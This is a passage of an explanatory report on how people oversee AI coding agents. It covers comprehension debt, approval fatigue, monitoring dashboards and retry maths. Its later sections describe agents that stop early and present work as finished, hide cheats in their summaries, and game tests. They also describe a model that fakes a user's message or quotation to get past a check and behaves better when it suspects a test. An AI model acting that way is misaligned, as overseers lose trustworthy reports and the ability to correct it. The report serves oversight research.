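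The Basecamp story is one executive's account of one product, and the models have improved since. Hansson says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that things are "quite different now", and he considers Basecamp 5 a much better product because of AI. *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails* (Tagwerker, 2026) reports from a conference that 37signals had stopped writing code by hand by September 2026 and was rewriting the server side of its email service in Rust, a programming language that Hansson says he hates and is happy never to look at. According to Norman's *What About Rails?*, Hansson told the same audience that people don't necessarily need to read what the models write.

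Newer models may well be better at keeping to a program's structure. But a company that has stopped looking at its code wouldn't notice if they weren't, at least until changes became slow or began to fail. People at 37signals could recognise the damage to Basecamp because they knew what its architecture had been.

### Understanding that never forms

People may not keep that kind of knowledge for long if they only prompt and review. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students. Each had up to 50 minutes to make a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn.

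The researchers randomly gave each student either an AI agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the student's code directly and let the student accept or reject its changes. The chatbot couldn't see the code and supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write the program or adapt the snippets by hand. Afterwards, all the students answered twelve questions about their own code without seeing the full program, including which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to extend the game with only the chatbot to help, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win.

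The agent users made a more accurate first version than the chatbot users, and in less time. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about their code, a large difference. Their advantage largely disappeared on the extension task, even though they started it with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent users did worse than the chatbot users.

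How students reviewed the agent's work may have mattered. Those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Even the careful reviewers averaged less than the chatbot group, so careful review may not fully replace writing the code. Many of the agent users knew that they understood less, and most still preferred the agent.

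This was a short study of students doing a small task with GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. It shows students failing to build an understanding of the code, so it can't show whether an expert's existing knowledge fades over months of supervising agents. Project managers often haven't written the code either, and have to rely on reading and on talking with the programmers who did. The result matters most for those programmers, because if they no longer write the code, the manager may have nobody to ask who knows it well.

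Some people at AI companies report that they understand the work less well than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher who hardly looks at raw code any more. These remarks don't show how common the experience is, but they come from people with plenty of expertise and good tools.

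The loss of understanding and the growth in volume make each other worse. Someone who has skipped the last ten changes needs longer to understand the eleventh, and is more tempted to skip that one too. Lyu and colleagues call code that a team accepts before anyone can explain or safely modify it "comprehension debt". The developers they interviewed often knew they were taking on this debt. One described a landmine in the AI-generated code that might eventually explode, but felt there was no choice except to keep moving. Some teams hand the maintenance back to AI and rely on tests to check the repairs. In the researchers' survey of 80 practitioners, 54% rated this approach as effective, the lowest figure for any of the twelve practices.

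### Large companies don't understand all their work either

No single person understands all of a large company's software, yet large companies sell products that mostly work. Having no one who understands the whole therefore can't be what makes agent projects unusually hard to oversee. The firm that He and colleagues studied already had about four million lines of code in 2024. Reading them at the shop manager's pace would take 10,000 hours, longer than reading everything the compiler agents wrote. Even before AI wrote most of the changes, reviewers approved about half of the pull requests without comment. Hansson, defending AI-written code in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, calls the code of many great companies "absolutely awful" after 3,000 people have worked on it.

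Companies function largely because somebody understands each part and others can find that person. Bodkin and colleagues apply this standard to their proposed audits, in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. If an expert leaves, those who continue to build on the expert's work would have a limited time to regain the missing understanding, about two months for an important system.

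In the compiler project, the equivalent of that expert left every three hours or so. A new session can read the notes much faster than a new employee can, so each departure disrupts the work less. But agent projects routinely lose everyone who has worked on a system within a single day, which rarely happens at a company.

Personal accountability is also weaker. An engineer who expects to answer for a mistake next month has a reason to check carefully today. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less prone to automation bias. An AI session won't still be running next month. The firm that uses it can't warn it or give the work to a more careful colleague next time, but can only change the instructions or choose another model. The proposal therefore makes the people who directed the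 work and accepted the result accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

This is sensible as long as those people can follow the work. If they can't, they may become what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

Agents may also share more of their errors than people do. Human colleagues differ in training and habits, so a second reader often catches what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss one serious fault in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their errors are unrelated, but one in ten does when they miss the same faults.

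Copies of the same model probably fall somewhere in between. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge the risk of shared errors in the healthcare project, where Claude models both wrote the code and reviewed it. For difficult decisions, the operator put the same question to models from several companies, none of which saw the others' answers. People who learned from the same textbooks or work for the same manager also share errors, and the case study doesn't measure how much worse the problem is with agents. Uniformity also makes problems easier to correct. When the operator confirmed a fault, agents searched the rest of the code for similar ones, and an approved lesson was available to every later session, whereas changing a habit among 3,000 engineers takes far longer.

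The slow conversations between people in large companies also help with oversight. Through them, a designer, a manager and a second programmer learn what a part of the product does and whom to ask about it. Hansson complains in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that communication between people is where productivity "goes to die", and says that the greatest gains come when one person works with the agents directly. He is probably right about speed, but working this way means fewer of those conversations. A firm could preserve the knowledge they spread by assigning each part of an agent-built program to a particular person and letting the agents work only as fast as that person can follow, but it would then lose much of the speed that made the agents attractive.

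## What do people do when they supervise coding agents, and do they catch the errors?

Putting one person in charge of each part of a program helps only if that person notices when the agents go wrong. Researchers have started to ask developers how they supervise agents, and a few experiments have measured how many errors supervisors catch. Most of this research covers jobs that take minutes or hours, so the supervisors had an easier task than anyone overseeing a project like the C compiler.

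### Before, during and after a run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents professionally at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted a plan with the agent. They also split the job into pieces they could test separately. When an agent's plan kept missing the point, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code by hand and let the agent do the rest. Another had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a conflicting one elsewhere hours later.

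Hardly anyone watched an agent while it worked. A few developers glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and an agent often finished before watching it seemed worthwhile. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Whenever an agent fixed a bug, developers felt they had to reread the code in case the agent had changed something else.

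To save time, developers used four rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they could judge the plan instead of the code. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had known the programming language Go for less than a month, reviewed every line of a feature written in it, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released the feature.

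A single fault can get past all four. The plan for the shop's invoicing program might include keeping old invoices readable, and the agent might write a suitably named function that fails on invoices from before 2020. The tests pass because none of them opens such an invoice. Someone skimming the code sees the function and moves on, and an owner who doesn't know the programming language can do little but trust it.

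Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code the developers had to review. But the interviews can't show how many faults the rules let through, because developers were describing what they remembered doing and nobody examined the code they had approved.

### Approving each step or interrupting when needed

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something seemed wrong. When users approve each step, the agent waits for them, so a mistake gets through only if they approve it without noticing, whereas under automatic approval the agent keeps working and a mistake can get through while they are looking elsewhere.

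Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 show people moving from approval towards interruption as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions increased as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts.)

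Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Experienced users may have learned where agents tend to go wrong and may focus their attention there. But users who are less attentive overall could produce the same figures. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a request. Once the agent stops asking for approval, the user has to interrupt it to make the same correction, so interruptions would rise even if corrections did not.

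The comparison also depends on the length of turns. If, hypothetically, a new user's turns contained 10 actions each and an experienced user's contained 30, the two rates would mean one interruption per 200 actions for the new user and one per 333 for the experienced user. The experienced user would interrupt more turns but intervene less often per action. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approval.

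Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Those questions help when the agent is unsure, but it is less likely to ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised.

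Researchers would need to know which mistakes users fail to stop to tell whether users are directing their attention better or just paying less attention. They could take sessions of similar difficulty, have independent reviewers find the serious mistakes, and measure what share of those mistakes users stopped and how quickly. If experienced users stopped a larger share than less experienced users, their attention would be better directed. If they interrupted more often but stopped the same share or less, the extra interruptions would have a cause other than better-directed attention. Researchers could also plant known mistakes, which would be easier than searching for real ones.

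Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with planted mistakes, although it tested only step-by-step approval. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

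Anthropic published these results to support replacing approval requests with that classifier. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they depend on. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who clicked quickly were probably more likely to reach 50 requests. But even if people caught dangerous commands at several times the 13.6% rate, they would still approve many of them.

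In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. Plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do, and people probably also think harder about a decision that affects the whole job than about one of many requests to run a command.

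The experiment is good evidence against relying on step-by-step approval. It doesn't show that people who watch and interrupt would do better, because no group did that. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so new users no longer start by approving each step. The February figures may therefore not describe how these users learn to supervise.

### Faster checking with the same misses

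If people overlook errors because an agent's record is tedious to read, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, answers questions by operating a web browser, so the results apply only indirectly to coding. But researchers can establish the right answers to such questions and count the errors that people miss.

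In the first study, participants used the standard display, a long list of the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed but still didn't reach the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza and two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

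The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still misread a price.

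For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a version of the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

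When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants rejected only with the old display. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the time saving could be due to chance.

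Much of this pattern probably arose because the check marks relied on the agent's own record. The researchers prepared the marks by hand, but a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still received a green one. The display therefore made the agent's account easier to navigate without adding independent evidence. For example, an agent might need a weekend ticket price but take the weekday price and record the requirement as met. A participant who clicked on the green mark would see a screenshot with a price highlighted where they expected one, and would feel surer for having checked. To catch the mistake, they would have to look outside the highlighted area and notice the date.

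Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest the green marks as one possible cause of the higher confidence. They also saw participants check the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Better navigation didn't help if the agent had never opened the right source, because that source wasn't in the record. Accuracy may also have changed little because participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves whichever display they had. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so real users might miss more errors.

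### Several agents at once

Developers increasingly supervise more than one agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research in June 2026 who all regularly ran several coding sessions at once. They estimated that they spent an average of 45% of their coding time this way, most commonly with three sessions. They typically started a second job because they were waiting for the first.

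They then had to keep track of everything. Most gave each agent separate files or subtasks to keep the agents from overwriting one another's work, and half kept written logs of decisions and results. One person had returned to a session and could neither remember nor find the original instructions. Many arranged their windows to see every agent at a glance, but still missed agents that had stopped with an error or a question.

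Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to take over much of this tracking. Before work starts, it flags tasks that would change the same file or depend on one another, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. While the agents work, it logs each session and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

Sixteen other developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, tried the tool in August 2026. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks on one app with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six tasks on a different app without it. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and which app each developer used with the tool.

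| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

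Long and colleagues conclude that making agents easier to monitor does not, by itself, make their work easier to verify. The dashboard shows that an agent has stopped, but a developer has to read the code to check whether it is right. An agent that is writing the wrong tax rule appears as running, and later as completed. Some participants also felt they knew the work less well with the tool. Switching between windows had forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing, and one described losing that as "giving up my internal representation". People who already understand less of the code because they didn't write it may therefore lose still more understanding when they also stop tracking the work.

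The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on participants' opinions. Participants didn't have to review the code, and although the researchers checked that completed tasks matched actual changes, they never measured whether participants could find faults. The 63% gain in speed also leaves out any time a later reviewer would need. Long and colleagues cite a more direct test. In a study of over 100 developers working with coding agents, 94% failed to detect sabotage by an agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings. The most common failing was that people barely reviewed the code.

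Older human-factors research gives a reason to expect people to miss more errors as they supervise more agents. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system that usually works, occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The review also found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. If the finding about practice applies to coding agents, those hours alone won't make users vigilant.

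The review predates language models and draws largely on tasks such as monitoring simulated aircraft systems, where the automation had a narrow job and failures were fairly easy to define. Coding agents make more varied mistakes, which could keep people more alert or wear them out. The testers who approved more dangerous commands after 50 requests do fit the pattern in the review. ParallelPilot reduced the effort of tracking agents, which should have left people more attention for checking the agents' work, but participants in the experiment also ran about one more agent.

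### Check-ins that adapt to the developer

Developers have similar worries about missed faults. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, and 10 about security weaknesses. Eleven wanted the agent to check in with them at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, but the paper also cites a 48-person study in which 81% of users preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

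Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn when a particular developer wants to be consulted. The developer can set firm rules, such as never changing files in a certain folder, and the scaffold enforces them whatever the model proposes. Softer preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible, go into the model's instructions when relevant.

For actions that no firm rule settles, a small statistical model estimates whether the developer would approve. It uses 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The method is logistic regression, which in its standard form gives this score:

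p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃)

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight that the model gives it, b is a constant, and σ is again the logistic function, so the score lies between 0 and 1. After each decision by the developer, the model adjusts its weights:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

Here y is 1 if the developer approved and 0 if they refused, and η is a small number that sets how fast the model learns. If the score p was 0.8 and the developer refused, y − p is −0.8, so similar actions will score lower next time. If the developer approved, y − p is only 0.2, because the model had already predicted that approval was likely.

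In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig lets an action that scores above 0.90 go ahead without flagging it. It also allows actions that score between 0.20 and 0.90, but flags them for the developer to inspect after the run. The agent stops to ask only when an action scores below 0.20. These thresholds are permissive. If the scores are accurate probabilities of approval, an action that the developer would refuse three times out of four can still go ahead, although Hedwig has separate checkpoints for plans and runs the project's tests.

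Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with simulated developers, running each setup only once. An AI judge decided that a cautious developer would want to approve four of the 11 file changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given written instructions to the same effect, asked about only two of the four. Claude Code asked a permissive developer nothing, but Hedwig asked four questions when none were needed.

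A system that learns from approvals also depends on how much thought people put into them. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. If many of those approvals are habitual, Hedwig could treat inattention as trust and check in even less often. It does record how carefully a developer reviews changes, and the developer can withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting the rest. Shukla and colleagues plan a controlled study with developers. Planting known faults in the study's code would show whether developers catch more of them when Hedwig checks in less often.

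## What do agents on long projects misreport, and why can restarts make it worse?

The less often a person checks an agent's work, the more they depend on what the agent reports about it. On a project that runs for days, the final report may be all that anyone reads. The agent's later sessions also depend on such reports.

### Skipped work and unmentioned cheats

Greenblatt's agents did months of useful work on large software projects. But on large tasks that were hard to check, they often stopped early and presented the job as finished, Greenblatt reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). The parts they skipped were mostly the trickier ones, where a gap wouldn't show immediately. In their summaries, they listed at length what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the missing parts vaguely or not at all.

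In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an asynchronous style, in which one operation can start before another has finished. He also asked it to let users interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent said it had deliberately kept the old functions so that older code would still work. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

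Agents usually answered direct questions like this honestly, but they seldom volunteered the information. The same was true of cheating. Greenblatt had several agents try to improve the same score in parallel, then asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach scored well only because it blatantly cheated. The merging agent didn't flag this, and Greenblatt wasted time having it combine and tune the results. When asked about cheating, it immediately said there had been some.

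Later agents on the same project often fail to mention an earlier cheat as well. Greenblatt suspects that they share the tendency to play down problems, and that misleading write-ups by earlier agents persuade them. (AI reviewers sometimes fall for the same write-ups.)

Restarts probably make direct questions less useful. Suppose an agent working on the shop's invoicing program can't get old invoices to open. It makes the program show a blank page instead of an error, and writes "old invoices supported" in the progress notes. The owner could learn about the failed attempts by asking that session. After a restart, the new session has only the code and the note, so if the owner asks whether old invoices work, it may say yes in good faith.

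Restarts can also help. Opus 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, tended to stop early near the limit of its context window, and Greenblatt often got better results by having one agent check what was missing and a fresh one continue the work. A new session is more likely to do the skipped work, provided the files show that it was skipped.

### How general are these observations?

Greenblatt based the report mainly on personal use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and also on other people's impressions. Greenblatt's use was unusual because the models ran unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task, but Greenblatt doesn't know how widely that applies and expects far fewer problems when people work closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

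The proposed cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for attempts that score well. If a grader can't distinguish complete work from work that only looks complete, both earn the same reward, and the second takes less effort. Greenblatt calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it consists mostly of learned habits rather than a plan to deceive. This would explain why the problems are worst on tasks that are hard to check. Some of the failures may instead reflect a lack of ability, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell which cause was responsible.

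An employee of an AI company who had sometimes called current models fairly well aligned replied that the problems were real but much milder than the ones researchers had feared. The employee argued that the models don't scheme against their overseers and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed, but was less sure that models never take steps to cover up mistakes.

Another reader objected to Greenblatt's remark that a human colleague who behaved this way would seem pathologically dishonest, arguing that a hundred new employees who each make the same mistake once are not like one employee who makes it a hundred times. That is a fair point about character, but it matters less to someone overseeing 2,000 sessions, because the mistakes end up in the same program either way and the next new session may well repeat them.

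Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. These forecasts were for tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.6. They excluded work that even human experts struggle to judge, where Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist.

### Cheating in government tests

Tests by other groups show that cheating, at least, is not limited to one user or one company's models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating across many models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters.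 AISI counts a model as attempting to cheat if it breaks the rules on what it may attack or goes beyond the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test.

An AI monitor read the full record of each run and found that every model attempted to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted the models to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

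In the most striking case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably report their attempts. They described the attempts as wrong less than half the time and often called them permitted. Greenblatt found models more forthcoming, but usually asked them whether they had finished something, which is a simpler question than whether a shortcut was allowed. An overseer will probably learn more by asking "Which files did you open outside the project folder?" than by asking "Did you cheat?"

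AISI's tests ask models to hack, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary software work. The rates also include failed attempts at cheating. AISI's staff check the records by hand and know of no cheating they missed in their published results.

*Reward hacking*, or earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded, is also much more common on some types of task than others. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ran 17 models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat or forbidding it. All 17 cheated on at least three tasks. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that involved a research pipeline and 2.9% on more specific ones. Every agent that attempted a task that involved certifying a model built its own evaluation and graded itself.

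### Have later models improved?

The best evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to search training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In comparable training environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

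That is a drop of about 70%, but the classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions and could easily miss a summary that describes a skipped part vaguely. Low rates also add up over a long project. If each of the C compiler's 2,000 sessions had a 0.18% chance of ending in a false report, the project would produce between three and four false reports on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. Training episodes differ from working sessions, so this only illustrates the scale.

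Cheating that earned a reward also became rarer, occurring in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes in one large group of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Much of the protection therefore came from graders that didn't reward the attempts. Anthropic still reports, based on its staff's everyday use, that the model often "exaggerates the completeness of its work".

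Anthropic's monitoring also found a few cases in which Fable 5.1 gave false information to another agent or to a safety check. In one, an agent refused to post a code review because the request came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new agent with a message falsely presented as the user's. The user's only actual instruction had been "post". The new agent would have had only the false message, without the first agent's recognition that the user hadn't approved the request. In another case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

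In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, on an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat with planted shortcuts. At first the model seemed to almost never cheat, but it did so in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Some of the cheating runs initially looked like grading errors because Fable 5.2 described its solutions in reassuring terms. However, the numbers in its descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and these differences mattered.

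In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These experiments were quick and tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 may behave better when it has reason to think someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own analysis found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but that Anthropic has said little about how this changes the model's behaviour. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about real projects than they used to be.

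Eight months into the year covered by Greenblatt's forecast, clear-cut false reports have become rarer, at least in Anthropic's training. Early stopping still happens, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still gives advice for when the model ends its turn before finishing the work. None of these tests replicates the long, hard-to-check projects on which Greenblatt based the forecast.

### Retrying until something passes

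Restarts could also produce false successes even if agents always reported honestly. A scaffold can discard an attempt that the checker rejected and let a fresh session try again. On a hard task, it may do this many times.

Let p be the probability that an attempt is sound and the checker accepts it, and q the probability that it is unsound but the checker accepts it anyway. Otherwise the checker rejects the attempt, which has probability 1 − p − q, and the scaffold starts another. The first attempt is a false success with probability q. For the second to be one, the checker must first reject the first attempt, so the probability is (1 − p − q)q. Adding up all the possible attempts gives

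q + (1 − p − q)q + (1 − p − q)²q + … = q/(p + q)

Suppose q is 0.01, so a single attempt has a 1% risk of false success. If p is 0.2, retrying until something passes gives an unsound result about 5% of the time (0.01/0.21). If the task is much harder and p is only 0.005, the figure is about 67% (0.01/0.015). The risk also depends on how many attempts the scaffold allows:

| Chance that an attempt is sound and passes | 1 attempt | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | Until one passes |
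|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 9% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 9% | 52% | 67% |

The checker is as reliable on later attempts as on the first. On the hardest task in the table, two thirds of accepted results would be false even if the agent had only one attempt. But a single attempt would fail 98.5% of the time, and the owner would learn that the agent couldn't do the job. With enough retries, almost all of these visible failures turn into passes, and most of those passes are false.

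In the earlier example of a 1,000-step project, redoing rejected work improved reliability because the agent got each step right 99% of the time, so sound work was far more common than mistakes the checker missed. On a task where only one attempt in 200 is sound, the checker could let through at most about one in 3,800 unsound attempts to keep false successes at 5% of accepted work.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p and q stay the same. In practice, sessions usually leave notes. A list of failed approaches can raise p, but notes and memory can also raise q. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution hidden where they could find it and memory carried over between games. The models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once a model had used it, it almost always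 used it again. Greenblatt also saw more cheating when more agent labour went into a task, including when several agents attempted it and the scaffold kept the best result. That could partly be because large tasks need more labour.

Attempts can also all make the same mistake. If every session misunderstands a tax rule in the same way, p is zero and any result that passes is wrong, no matter how many attempts the scaffold makes.

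Long projects probably make the ratio of q to p worse. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between agents' success on the tests they could see and their real success. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines. On some programs of over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that an agent passed every visible test but had no real success.

Cheating is often quicker as well. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. If a scaffold runs copies in parallel and keeps the first result that passes, a cheating copy is more likely to finish first. The benchmark's designers had hardened its checkers against cheating, and none of the attempts earned any reward, so q can be very low when people put enough work into the checker.

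### What the discarded attempts would have revealed

An overseer who sees only the attempt that passed can't tell how many attempts came before it. Suppose half the shop's jobs are fairly easy for the agent, with p = 0.2, and half are very hard, with p = 0.005, while q is 0.01 for both. The owner doesn't know which jobs are which. If the scaffold always retries until something passes, about 5% of the finished easy jobs and 67% of the finished hard ones will be unsound, so a finished job has about a 36% chance of being unsound overall.

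Knowing the number of attempts would change this estimate a lot. If the first attempt passed, the job was probably easy, and the risk is about 9%. If the scaffold discarded 59 attempts before one passed, the job was almost certainly hard, and the risk is about 67%, even though the code could look just as convincing.

An overseer can learn even more from the contents of the discarded attempts. If 59 versions of the invoicing program all failed the same test of old invoices, the owner has a good reason to look at how the sixtieth passed it. That version may be a real solution, or it may just recognise the test's sample invoice and return a stored total. Even an honest final report might not mention the failed attempts, because after a restart the last session may not know they happened.

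### Cheats that spread between agents

Agents may also copy cheats from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis plan fixed in advance. The experiments used six models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

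Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, as if a test of addition expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. Every correct program failed that test. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to get around the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

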